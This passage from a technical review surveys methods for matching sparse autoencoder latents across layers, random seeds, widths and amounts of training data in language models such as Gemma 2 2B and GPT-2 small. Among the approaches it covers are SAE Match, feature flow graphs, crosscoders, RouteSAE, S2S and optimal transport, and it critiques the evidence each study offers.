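P(10→12) ≈ P(11→12) × P(10→11)

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, which form 325 pairs, but composing matches requires solving the assignment problem for only the 25 adjacent pairs. However, errors accumulate with each step. If 90% of the matches at each step were correct and the errors were independent, a chain of five steps would be correct about 59% of the time, and a chain of ten steps about 35%.

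Balagansky and colleagues compared composed matches with direct ones, starting from layers 10, 12 and 20. They had a language model judge whether the descriptions of the matched latents meant the same thing. Similarity declined gradually with distance but remained substantial for about five layers. The composed matches did reasonably well between nearby layers, especially late in the model, but were worse than the direct ones between layers farther apart.

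### Testing SAE Match on Gemma 2

In one comparison, the paper measures how close the matched weights are with and without folding during the search, using folded weights to compute the distance in both cases. Folded matching gives clearly smaller distances, but this result was almost guaranteed because folded matching minimizes that same distance.

The language model's labels are more informative. GPT-4o mini compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of each pair of matched latents and labelled the pair SAME, MAYBE or DIFFERENT. Each experiment used about 1,600 comparisons, from 100 chains of matched latents across 16 layers. Folding led to more favourable labels and improved the matching score, the probability that two matched latents are active together.

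Almost no pairs in the early layers got a verdict of SAME, but the share began to rise after layer 10. The matching score followed a similar pattern, though it stayed above zero in the early layers.

Balagansky and colleagues mainly attribute the poor early matches to uneven sparsity. In the SAEs they used for layers 0 to 5, the average number of latents active per token was 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. If 141 latents are active in one layer and 59 in the next, many of the 141 can't have an active partner. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched latents reconstructed the next layer's vectors better.

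This explains at most part of the pattern. The average number of active latents stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, yet the verdicts don't improve until after layer 10. Making the SAEs more even also improved reconstruction but not the verdicts. Early latents may instead respond to several unrelated things and be hard to describe, as Balagansky and colleagues also suggest.

Bad descriptions could have the same effect. In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found a latent in layer 3 and another in layer 4 that both respond to the word fragment "aur" and have a correlation of 0.998. GPT-3.5 had described the layer 3 latent as "names followed by a country or position". A judge who saw only the descriptions would probably have called this pair DIFFERENT. If latents in early layers respond to fragments more often, their matches may be better than the verdicts suggest.

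Balagansky and colleagues also compared matching on encoder weights alone with matching on decoder weights alone, but only between layers 19 and 20. Decoder weights did about as well as the full set, while encoder weights did badly. Folding may help explain the decoder result, because it multiplies the decoder weights by the thresholds and divides the encoder weights by them. With thresholds well above 1, the decoder weights account for most of the combined distance.

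### Skipping a layer with matched latents

If the matches are good, they should help predict the next layer's vectors. Balagansky and colleagues encoded the residual stream after one layer, moved each activation to the matched latent in the next layer's SAE, and decoded the result with that SAE. They then ran the rest of the model on the decoded vector, skipping a layer, and measured how much the loss increased. The loss is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token.

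The increase was small from layer 10 onwards. It was smallest on general web text, and larger on code when they skipped the last layer.

However, the loss could stay low even if the matches contributed nothing, because most layers change the residual stream only slightly and skipping one often does little damage. A better comparison is with a baseline that makes no matches. For this baseline, Balagansky and colleagues encoded and decoded the earlier layer's vector with that layer's SAE, then substituted the result for the later layer's vector. In the early layers, the baseline reconstructed the later vector better than the matched latents did. In later layers, folded matching did only as well as the baseline. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, the matched latents gave a higher loss than the baseline.

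The test therefore shows that many late matches are good enough not to do much damage, but not that the matched latents predict what the layer adds. (Cao and colleagues later used replacement to test matches found by optimal transport.)

In the test on layers 20 and 21, Balagansky and colleagues also compared five pairs of SAEs with different levels of sparsity. Matched latents reconstructed the next layer best when about 70 were active per token. With fewer, the SAEs missed too much of the vector. With more than 100, matching them all correctly became harder, and the bad matches pushed the reconstruction in the wrong direction.

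### Tracing where a latent comes from

One-to-one matching pairs every latent with one in the next layer, even if that next layer has just created the feature. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement and let several latents share the same best match. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they find the latent with the most similar decoder direction at each of three earlier points: the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its feed-forward output.

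The three cosines suggest where the latent came from:

| Cosine with the stream before the layer | Cosine with attention or feed-forward output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Already present, but changed by this layer |
| Low | High | Created by this layer |
| Low | Low | Not explained by a single similar direction |

The similarity that counts as high differs from layer to layer. Laptev and colleagues repeat the search backwards through the model to build a flow graph, which connects a latent to its likely predecessors in each earlier layer.

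One of Laptev and colleagues' graphs starts from a layer 24 latent for particle physics in Gemma 2 2B. Most of its links in the middle layers join similar latents in the residual stream. At layer 17, however, the best match in the previous layer's residual stream has a cosine similarity of only 0.48, while a feed-forward latent for gauge theories reaches 0.79. The descriptions also shift there, from measurements in particle physics to gauge bosons. They suggest that the feed-forward network added the more theoretical meaning to an existing feature.

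Another flow graph may explain why, in earlier research, strongly activating a latent for mentions of London produced text about fashion and design. In the graph, the latent's predecessors in the first half of the model have descriptions related to fashion. But Laptev and colleagues already knew about the fashion text when they built the graph, so this is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the side effect beforehand.

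### How well the flow graphs predict what latents do

To test the method, Laptev and colleagues ran it on text ranging from children's stories to Python code and grouped latents by which of their predecessors were active when they fired. The cosines usually differed between the groups as expected. For example, latents that fired with only their feed-forward match tended to have a high cosine with that match and a low one with their match in the previous layer. But the largest group consisted of latents that fired when none of their three best matches did. The same latent could also belong to different groups on different tokens.

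They also removed a latent's predecessor on a single token and checked whether the latent turned off. Removing the most similar predecessor worked much better than removing a random one of the top five. When a latent had active predecessors in both the residual stream and another part of the layer, they usually had to remove all of them to turn the latent off.

Some of this effect follows from the geometry. If a predecessor writes a direction that has a cosine of 0.9 with the target's, subtracting its contribution removes most of what it added along the target's direction. The target latent might therefore turn off even if the layer does nothing with the predecessor. The test also left out latents with no active predecessor, which the method explains worst.

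The main practical question is whether the graphs help researchers steer a model, which means changing its output by strengthening or weakening particular latents. Laptev and colleagues started with ten latents related to physics, built flow graphs from them, and weakened the latents in the graphs while the model completed a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini rated the resulting text on its coherence and on how much of it was about scientific concepts.

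Weakening latents in several layers suppressed the topic better than weakening only the original ten, and the result depended less on exactly how strong the intervention was. Laptev and colleagues suggest that several small changes disturb the model less than one large one. Steering over several layers to promote a topic usually made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

The suppression test used one topic and one prompt, so it's weak evidence for a general advantage. The flow graphs also gave the researchers more latents to intervene on. Weakening the same number of unrelated latents would have shown how much of the improvement came from choosing the right ones.

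In an appendix, Laptev and colleagues compared several ways of using latents in layer 14 to reconstruct layer 15's vectors. Matching each latent to the one with the highest cosine similarity beat every one-to-one matching they tried, which is a problem for SAE Match. Folding helped to adjust the size of the activations but hardly changed which latents matched, except when the search included the encoder biases. The result covers only one pair of layers, but an unfair implementation is unlikely to explain it, since two of SAE Match's three authors also worked on this paper.

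### Strong effects between dissimilar latents

The flow graphs leave a latent unexplained when it has low cosine similarity with everything that precedes it. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied how often this hides a causal connection. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M's residual stream after layers 7 and 8 and on the feed-forward output of layer 8. They then looked for groups of three latents in which one from the stream after layer 7 and one from the feed-forward output together predict one in the stream after layer 8.

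For each group, they took the tokens on which the two earlier latents were both active, removed the feed-forward latent's contribution and measured the change in the target. In 38,125 of the 262,735 groups, the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. A search by cosine with a cutoff of 0.7 would have missed 88.0% of these groups, because the target's cosine with both earlier latents was below 0.7. A cutoff of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1% of the 38,125 groups.

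High cosine similarity was still good evidence of a connection. Among groups where the feed-forward latent and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all groups. So searching for high cosine similarity finds mostly real connections but misses many others.

However, a change of two standard deviations can be small compared with a latent's activation. Droste and colleagues' formula appears to calculate the standard deviation over all tokens, and a latent is inactive on most of them. If a latent has an activation of 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 0.03, so a drop from 1 to 0.94 would count as a strong effect. This could be one reason why so many latents with a low cosine similarity to the target qualify.

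Cosine similarity did better in Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked groups in that model, and both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the tested groups with a strong effect. Choosing the same number of groups by the cosine between the feed-forward latent and the target would have found 68.2% of the strong effects.

These results are a problem for anyone who uses cosines to find what makes a latent fire, but less so for anyone looking for similar latents. One latent can help activate another without representing the same thing. For example, a latent for "Barack" may help activate one for American politics, but we wouldn't expect the two to write the same direction.

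### Comparing activations instead

Balcells and colleagues also tried decoder cosines but abandoned them after unpromising early results. They doubted the measure because the organization of the residual stream might change between layers and because the cosine ignores the data that passes through the model. Instead, they ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens from the Pile and correlated the activations of all latents in adjacent layers.

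One of the researchers chose the correlation threshold for a match by looking at random pairs of latents with their descriptions, judging whether the two meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold accordingly. The researcher settled on 0.95, much higher than the 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons in separately trained models. One chain of matches runs through the model's first layers with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Its latents respond to the word "panic" and related expressions of fear.

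More than half of the latents in each layer had no such match in a neighbouring layer, and this rose to about 80% in the later layers. Some depended on a combination of several earlier latents rather than a single counterpart. (A 2026 study of gene models matched only 2 to 3% of features between adjacent layers.)

Matches became rarer with depth in GPT-2 small, whereas the verdicts on SAE Match improved with depth. The two studies used different models and SAEs, so the matching method may not explain the difference. But GPT-2's early matches came from activations, which don't depend on descriptions of the latents, so it is risky to conclude from the SAE Match verdicts that early layers in general have few matching latents.

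Balcells and colleagues also ablated latents and measured the effect on latents in the next layer. The average effect increased with correlation, but many correlated pairs showed little effect. Ablation may have missed the effect in some of these pairs, because if two latents can each activate the same latent in the next layer, that latent stays active when only one of them is removed.

Measuring correlations between rare latents takes a lot of text. Even with 10 million tokens, 86% of the latent pairs in layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer. Most of these pairs are presumably unrelated, and using 100 million tokens hardly changed the correlations. But a high correlation based on fewer than ten shared tokens could still be spurious.

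Neuronpedia shows both types of comparison for some latents. Its list of similar features ranks other latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, and its table of correlated neurons ranks neurons by how closely their activations follow the latent's. For an SAE trained on the residual stream, the "neurons" in this table are coordinates of the stream, not the feed-forward neurons that Gurnee and colleagues compared. Both lists show only the top matches, so a latent or neuron missing from them may still be similar.

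### Learning latents that span several layers

All these methods match latents from SAEs that were trained separately. An alternative is to train the SAEs so that the latents already correspond. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed one way to do this, which they call a sparse crosscoder. It reads the residual stream at several layers at once and describes all of them with a single list of latents:

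h = f(Σₗ W_enc⁽ˡ⁾ xₗ + b)

x̂ₗ = W_dec⁽ˡ⁾ h + bₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l. Each latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for every layer. Latent 300 is therefore the same unit in layers 5 and 6 even if the feature's direction changes between them, whereas a search by cosine similarity would miss that match.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, criticize crosscoders on two grounds. A crosscoder for L layers has about L times as many parameters as an SAE for one layer, though a separate SAE for each layer would need just as many. Also, because a feature's activation combines all the layers, it's hard to identify or change how active the feature is at any one layer.

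RouteSAE instead uses one ordinary SAE for all the layers. For each token, a small network called a router adds up the vectors from the layers and uses the sum to assign each layer a probability. The SAE receives the vector from the layer with the highest probability, multiplied by that probability. The latents have the same meaning and direction whichever layer the vector comes from, so they don't need to be matched between layers.

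Shi and colleagues tested RouteSAE on the middle half of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. With 64 active latents per token, RouteSAE produced 22.5% more latents that passed their interpretability filter than an SAE trained on a single layer, and GPT-4o's interpretability ratings averaged 22.3% higher. Their crosscoder produced only about 200 such latents, compared with over 4,000 for RouteSAE. But they had to write their own crosscoder because they had no official code, and they acknowledge that their filter's activation threshold may have been too high for it.

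RouteSAE is less useful for following a feature through the model. It reads only one layer per token, so its normal output doesn't show whether a feature is present in several layers at once. It also assumes that a feature keeps the same direction in every layer, an assumption crosscoders avoid.

### Training each layer to predict the next

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) introduces S2S, a method that gives each layer its own latents and trains them to predict the next layer's latents. In the first of two phases, each layer's encoder selects 64 active latents, and its decoder uses them to predict the residual stream after the next layer. The last layer's decoder predicts the model's next-token probabilities instead.

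The second phase allows only 32 active latents and works backwards from the last layer. The decoder again predicts the next vector in the residual stream, but now the next layer's frozen encoder converts that prediction into latents. Training reduces the difference between these latents and those the real vector produces. It therefore penalizes an error in the predicted vector only if the error changes the next layer's latents.

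To measure how closely the latents of adjacent layers correspond, Kaneko and colleagues multiply the next layer's encoder weights by the current layer's decoder weights:

M = W_enc⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ W_dec⁽ᵗ⁾

Each column of M shows how strongly one latent's output direction would raise or lower each latent in the next layer. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest targets accounted for an average share of 0.231 of a column's total strength (ignoring signs) for ordinary SAEs, 0.374 for crosscoders and 0.545 for S2S. The results were similar in the other seven models.

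S2S training rewards predictable links between layers, so we should expect the links to become more concentrated. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their steering and ablation results as the main independent evidence. They steered each model towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers, adjusting every method so that it changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The exception was sentiment in Pythia-160M, the second-smallest model.

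Removing the most active latents also changed the output more with S2S than with an SAE trained to preserve the model's output. Divergence from the original next-token probabilities increased by an average of 0.216 with S2S and 0.185 with the output-trained SAE. This suggests that the latents matter to the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that linked latents in adjacent layers have the same meaning. Kaneko and colleagues had language models describe linked latents and judge whether they expressed the same concept. The answer was yes more often for S2S than for the output-trained SAE, though the researchers call this check preliminary.

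They also tested a version in which all the layers share one encoder but have separate decoders. Its links were less concentrated than those of ordinary SAEs (0.207 in GPT-2 Large), and it preserved the model's output worst of all the methods. Giving latents the same index in every layer evidently isn't enough to make them correspond. RouteSAE may have the same problem, although it also shares its decoder, and Kaneko and colleagues didn't test it.

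S2S took 12.3 hours to train for Gemma 2 2B on one GPU, compared with 8.2 hours for ordinary SAEs. The larger obstacle for most researchers is that crosscoders, RouteSAE and S2S all require new training. Latents in existing collections such as Gemma Scope, which have descriptions on Neuronpedia, still have to be matched across layers after training.

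## When a feature has several partners or none, from 2024

One-to-one matching can create false pairs of SAE latents, as it can with image filters, because it assigns a partner even to a latent that has no counterpart in the other SAE.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) matched latents between two SAEs that they trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data. In one matched pair, according to a language model's descriptions, one latent responds to medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other responds to mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols. Matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions both produced this pair. Its average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6, far above what two random directions would give, so a similarity above chance isn't enough to show that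 a match is genuine.

Requiring a minimum similarity removes most such pairs but leaves some latents without a partner. Some of these partly match several latents in the other SAE, and others have nothing similar there.

### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when several latents in one SAE together cover what a single latent covers in another. A small SAE might have one latent for fruit, while a larger one has separate latents for apples, citrus and berries. None of the three is equivalent to the fruit latent, but at least one of them fires wherever it does.

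In absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should fire. Suppose SAE A has a latent for fruit and another for apples, and both fire on "apple". In SAE B, the fruit latent fires on every fruit except apples, and the apple latent writes the directions for both "apple" and "fruit". Looking at B's fruit latent alone would not explain why it misses apples.

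Suvorikova and colleagues show with a calculation why training can favour absorption. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and A's latents each have an activation of 1 on "apple". Together they add 2 to the sum of activations that the sparsity penalty is based on. A single latent that writes the combined vector gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

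Absorption also changes the direction that the apple latent writes. In this example, the new direction's cosine similarity with the original apple direction is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the fruit component were slightly stronger, the similarity would fall below 0.7, a common cutoff for a match, and A's apple latent would seem to have no counterpart.

If wider SAEs split features more finely, the choice of width partly determines which latents exist. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no width gives the definitive set. They matched latents between SAEs of different widths by decoder cosine. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, writing that features vary with the size of the SAE and can be merged across SAEs.

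### SAEs that differ only in their seed

Two SAEs can learn different features even if they have the same width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and found that the resulting sets of latents could differ substantially.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for each latent separately. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. They used the same billion tokens in the same order for every SAE and varied only the starting weights. All 96 SAEs describe the same layer of the same model, so differences in the model can't explain any disagreement between them.

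For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, about 75% of them did. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. About half the latents were stable (44.7% in one of the paper's tables and 52.2% in another), and 8% to 10% were unstable. One-to-one matching picked out almost the same latents as best-partner search.

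Stable and unstable latents tended to respond to different things. One unstable latent's description was about words that start with "Tor", while a stable one's was about "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable latents' descriptions and 32.0% of the stable ones'. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent as stable or unstable from its description alone in 88 of 100 cases.

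Unstable latents also mattered less individually. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, so the unstable group had about 1.6 times as many firings in total. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions.

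They repeated the measurement for other models, layers and widths. This table gives the share of unstable latents in some of those settings:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
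| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Width has no consistent effect on the share of latents that are unstable. Even where the share fell as width increased, the number of unstable latents rose, from about 3,600 to 5,800 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the training method. SAEs that kept the 80 largest activations per token explained 90.2% of the variance in GPT-2's layer 7, and 11.8% of their latents were unstable. JumpReLU SAEs with about 93 active latents explained the same share of the variance, with 3.8% of their latents unstable. SAEs with a plain ReLU and a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but their reconstructions were worse.

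### How much training data a match needs

To study the effect of the amount of training data, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens for one layer in each of three models, then matched their latents one-to-one to those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosines were above 0.7. Some of the SAEs used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens rather than a fixed number for each token.

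| Model | Type of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction needed far less data. The Gemma BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points in the share of loss recovered. So an SAE can reconstruct a layer well even if most of its latents don't match another SAE's.

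The results look better without the minimum cosine. The encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents at 5 million tokens and 83.5% at 50 million. But the two matchings also agree on the pair about cancer and mathematics.

Even these percentages may be too high for SAEs with different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same number in both SAEs (in one pair, both are 1507). Among at least 16,384 latents, this would be very unlikely unless the training runs began with the same random weights. If they did, some latents may match partly because they started out identical.

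It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from data alone. Ghosh and colleagues write that every run had the same number of training steps and that each selected activation was used only once. These can't both be true if the batch size was fixed and the runs used different amounts of data. If the runs on less data were also shorter, some of the improvement may come from longer training.

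Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. With more data, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues suggests why more data might not remove the rest. They proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents. If several sets of latents are equally good, more data won't make one better than the others.

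### Artefacts of training or a sample of real features

A latent that other training runs don't reproduce may be an artefact, a direction that training arrived at by chance and that corresponds to nothing in the model. Or it may capture a real feature that the other SAEs left out, because the model has more features than an SAE has latents and each SAE learns only a sample of them.

The unstable latents in GPT-2 contribute little, and their number depends on the training method. Both findings are what we would expect if unmatched latents are artefacts. But these latents could also be real features that seldom appear, since such features would also contribute little, and the training method could affect which of them an SAE picks up.

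Widening an SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share only from 8.0% to 5.1%. This counts against the simplest version of the sampling explanation, in which each SAE samples at random from a larger set of features, because a wide enough SAE should have room for nearly all of them. Suppose the original SAE fills about 1,300 places at random from a pool of rare features. For each of those features to reappear in at most 5% of other SAEs, the pool must contain at least 26,000 features. An SAE with 65,536 latents has room for that many, so most of the instability should have disappeared. However, the pool could be much larger than 26,000, and a wider SAE may use its extra latents to split common features instead of representing more rare ones.

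Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built new SAEs of the original size from the pool. After brief training, an SAE built from the latents that recurred most often reconstructed the layer about as well as an ordinary one. An SAE built from those that recurred least often did worse than one trained just as briefly from random weights. This result is hard to explain if the rarest latents are just as real as the others. However, training also moved some of the most reproducible latents towards less reproducible directions, so those directions must help somewhat with reconstruction.

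A plausible description isn't enough to show that a latent is real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few latents were stable across seeds, but a language model could write descriptions that predicted well where some of these latents fired.

Their own explanation combines parts of both interpretations. The unstable latents differ from seed to seed, but the directions they write occupy much the same region of the residual stream. The main dimensions of this region in one SAE accounted for another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as the other SAE's own main dimensions did. The region may therefore be real even though each SAE divides it up differently.

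They tested whether this could happen with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions of their own, and another 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, even though those features were real too. Any two directions in a plane that aren't parallel can be combined to produce every vector in it, so many different pairs of directions can describe the same data.

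The region in GPT-2 is much less compact than a plane. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable latents spread over about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable ones. Two regions that size would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way. Where this does happen, it makes sense to compare groups of latents, as with the 2015 image filters that spanned the same subspace.

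### Matching with divisible shares

Optimal transport gives each latent an amount of mass and moves all the mass of one SAE onto the latents of the other. It chooses the moves that minimize the total dissimilarity between paired latents, weighted by the mass moved. A latent can split its mass among several partners.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2024) introduced soft matching, which gives all the units in a network equal mass. If one network has two units and the other has three, each of the two has a mass of ½ and each of the three receives ⅓, so at least one unit has to divide its mass. If both networks have the same number of units, no unit has to divide its mass, and the best one-to-one matching is also an optimal plan. Suvorikova and colleagues got the same result from both methods when they compared SAEs of equal width. Soft matching therefore wouldn't help with the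 earlier example of six face filters in one network and five in another, because the layers have the same number of filters overall.

Suvorikova and colleagues instead give each latent mass in proportion to its energy, which is its average squared activation when its decoder direction has length 1. Write aⱼ for latent j's share of the total energy in one SAE, and bₖ for latent k's share in the other. The plan is a table of amounts Pⱼₖ that minimizes

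Σ Pⱼₖ × 2(1 − sⱼₖ)

where sⱼₖ is the activation similarity of the two latents. Each row of the table must add up to aⱼ and each column to bₖ. A latent that fires rarely and weakly has little mass, so a false match for it adds little to the total.

Suppose a latent that has an activation of 1 on 25 tokens is split into two latents in the other SAE. One has an activation of 1 on 16 of those tokens, and the other on the remaining nine.

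| | Larger part | Smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original latent's energy | 16/25 = 64% | 9/25 = 36% |
| Activation similarity with the original | 16/√(25 × 16) = 0.8 | 9/√(25 × 9) = 0.6 |
| Partner in a one-to-one match | Yes | No |
| Share of mass received | 64% | 36% |

In general, a part that carries a fraction m of the energy has a similarity of √m with the whole. One-to-one matching drops the smaller part or forces it onto an unrelated latent. A cutoff of 0.7 would also exclude the smaller part, and if the latent had split into three equal parts, each would have a similarity of only 0.58 and the cutoff would exclude them all. The transport plan keeps every part but still assigns the split a cost, which is 0.64 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.54 here, so a high total cost doesn't necessarily mean that one SAE lacks something the other has.

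For absorption, suppose that 36% of the energy of A's fruit latent comes from apples, where its activation equals that of A's apple latent. If we set the fruit latent's energy to 1, the apple latent's is 0.36, and the cheapest plan is:

| | B's fruit latent | B's apple latent |
|---|---|---|
| A's fruit latent | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| A's apple latent | 0 | 0.36 |

In the transport plan, half the mass of B's apple latent comes from A's fruit latent. One-to-one matching would miss this, because it would pair fruit with fruit at a similarity of 0.8 and apple with apple at 1.0, which looks like good agreement.

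Both examples consider a few latents in isolation. In a full SAE, how one latent's mass is divided also depends on thousands of other latents, so the shares may be harder to interpret. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a penalty that spreads mass over more partners, which makes the plan easier to compute and its uncertainty easier to estimate. When they compared small SAEs with themselves, 99.8% of the mass stayed on the same latent with the penalty set to 0.10, but only 68.8% did at 0.30. With the stronger penalty, a latent can appear to have several partners just because the method spread its mass.

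### When the two shares disagree

A transport plan gives two percentages for each pair of latents, because the same amount of mass can be a large share of one latent and a small share of the other. Suvorikova and colleagues found a clear example in a pair of latents from two SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories. Both latents respond most to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass.

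The two percentages imply that the second latent has about 1.8 times the first one's share of energy, so the first could account for at most about 55% of the second. The second latent may have other functions as well, or it may fire on much the same tokens but more strongly, since activation similarity ignores the size of the activations while energy doesn't. A researcher would have to look at where the rest of the second latent's mass comes from to know which is right.

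### The same SAEs on different texts

Energy and activation similarity both depend on the text, so two SAEs can match more closely on one subject than on another. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs for TinyStories-1M on 768 story excerpts about animals and 768 about families. With the penalty at 0.30, the average transport cost was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for families. This 2.6% difference is small, but all 190 pairs from a larger set of 20 SAEs had a higher cost on the family stories.

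About 64% of the difference came from changes in how much energy each latent had, and 36% from changes in which latents fired together. Comparing decoder directions can't detect either kind of change. Only 1.1% of latents had a partner with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, whereas about 30% had one with an activation similarity that high.

This dependence on the text is well established only for TinyStories-1M. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with ten seeds each, the difference between the two topics was too small to distinguish from zero. However, larger changes can partly cancel out and leave a small total, as in an earlier comparison on GPT-2 with five seeds, where the two components had opposite signs.

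In the three larger models, the disagreement was concentrated in latents with little energy. Latents that together held about 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost, while the strongest latents, which held about 50% of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents fire less often.

### What changes between layers

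The studies of seeds, widths, data and transport all compared SAEs trained on the same layer. Any real feature in that layer was available to both SAEs, so a missing counterpart must result from SAE training. When the SAEs are trained on different layers, a counterpart may also be missing because the feature disappeared before the later layer or because the later layer created it.

To separate these causes, a researcher needs to know how often matches fail within one layer. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a latent has on average a 25% chance of having no match in another SAE for the same layer, so a missing match in layer 8 is weak evidence that layer 8 removed the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 21 SAEs for each GPT-2 layer and found that the latents with a match in the next layer were mostly stable. Researchers could avoid many false disappearances by training at least two SAEs per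 layer and following only the latents that recur.

Optimal transport also handles new features poorly, because the plan must deliver exactly the mass assigned to each latent in the later layer. If a new feature holds 5% of that layer's energy, the plan has to take that 5% from unrelated latents in the earlier layer. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse a variant that lets the masses differ but penalises the difference, which would be a better choice for matching between layers.

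Transport plans can be chained across layers, like the one-to-one matches in SAE Match, except that the shares multiply. If 64% of a latent's mass goes to a partner in the next layer, and half of that partner's mass goes to a latent in the layer after, then 32% of the first latent's mass reaches the third by that route. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that chained and direct plans agree if latents only split into parts that fire on separate inputs and there is no spreading penalty. The proof doesn't cover latents that merge or absorb one another.

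A simpler way to allow several partners is to measure overlap in one direction only. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) links a latent to one in a later layer if the earlier latent fires on a large enough share of the tokens where the later one fires. The two must also fire together at least twice as often as expected by chance, because otherwise a latent that fires on nearly every token would link to every later latent. A general latent can then have many specific partners without closely resembling any of them.

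Stecher and colleagues applied this to two Pythia models at seven points in training, with a separate SAE for each layer at each point. They tracked latents over time by correlating activations, and about 50 in each model persisted through most of training. Their firing patterns settled early, but their decoder directions kept changing, so a search by decoder cosine would have failed to match them. Using separate SAEs creates the same ambiguity over time as between layers, because when a latent seems to disappear, the next SAE may just not have learned it.

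## Testing whether matched units do the same work

Two units can fire on the same tokens or write the same direction and still do different jobs in the model. Foote and colleagues didn't test whether the neurons in each of their 60 pairs do the same job. The 2018 translation studies erased well-matched neurons but didn't compare the effects with those of erasing their counterparts. A direct test is to remove each unit of a pair in turn and compare the changes in the model's output.

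### Effect similarity

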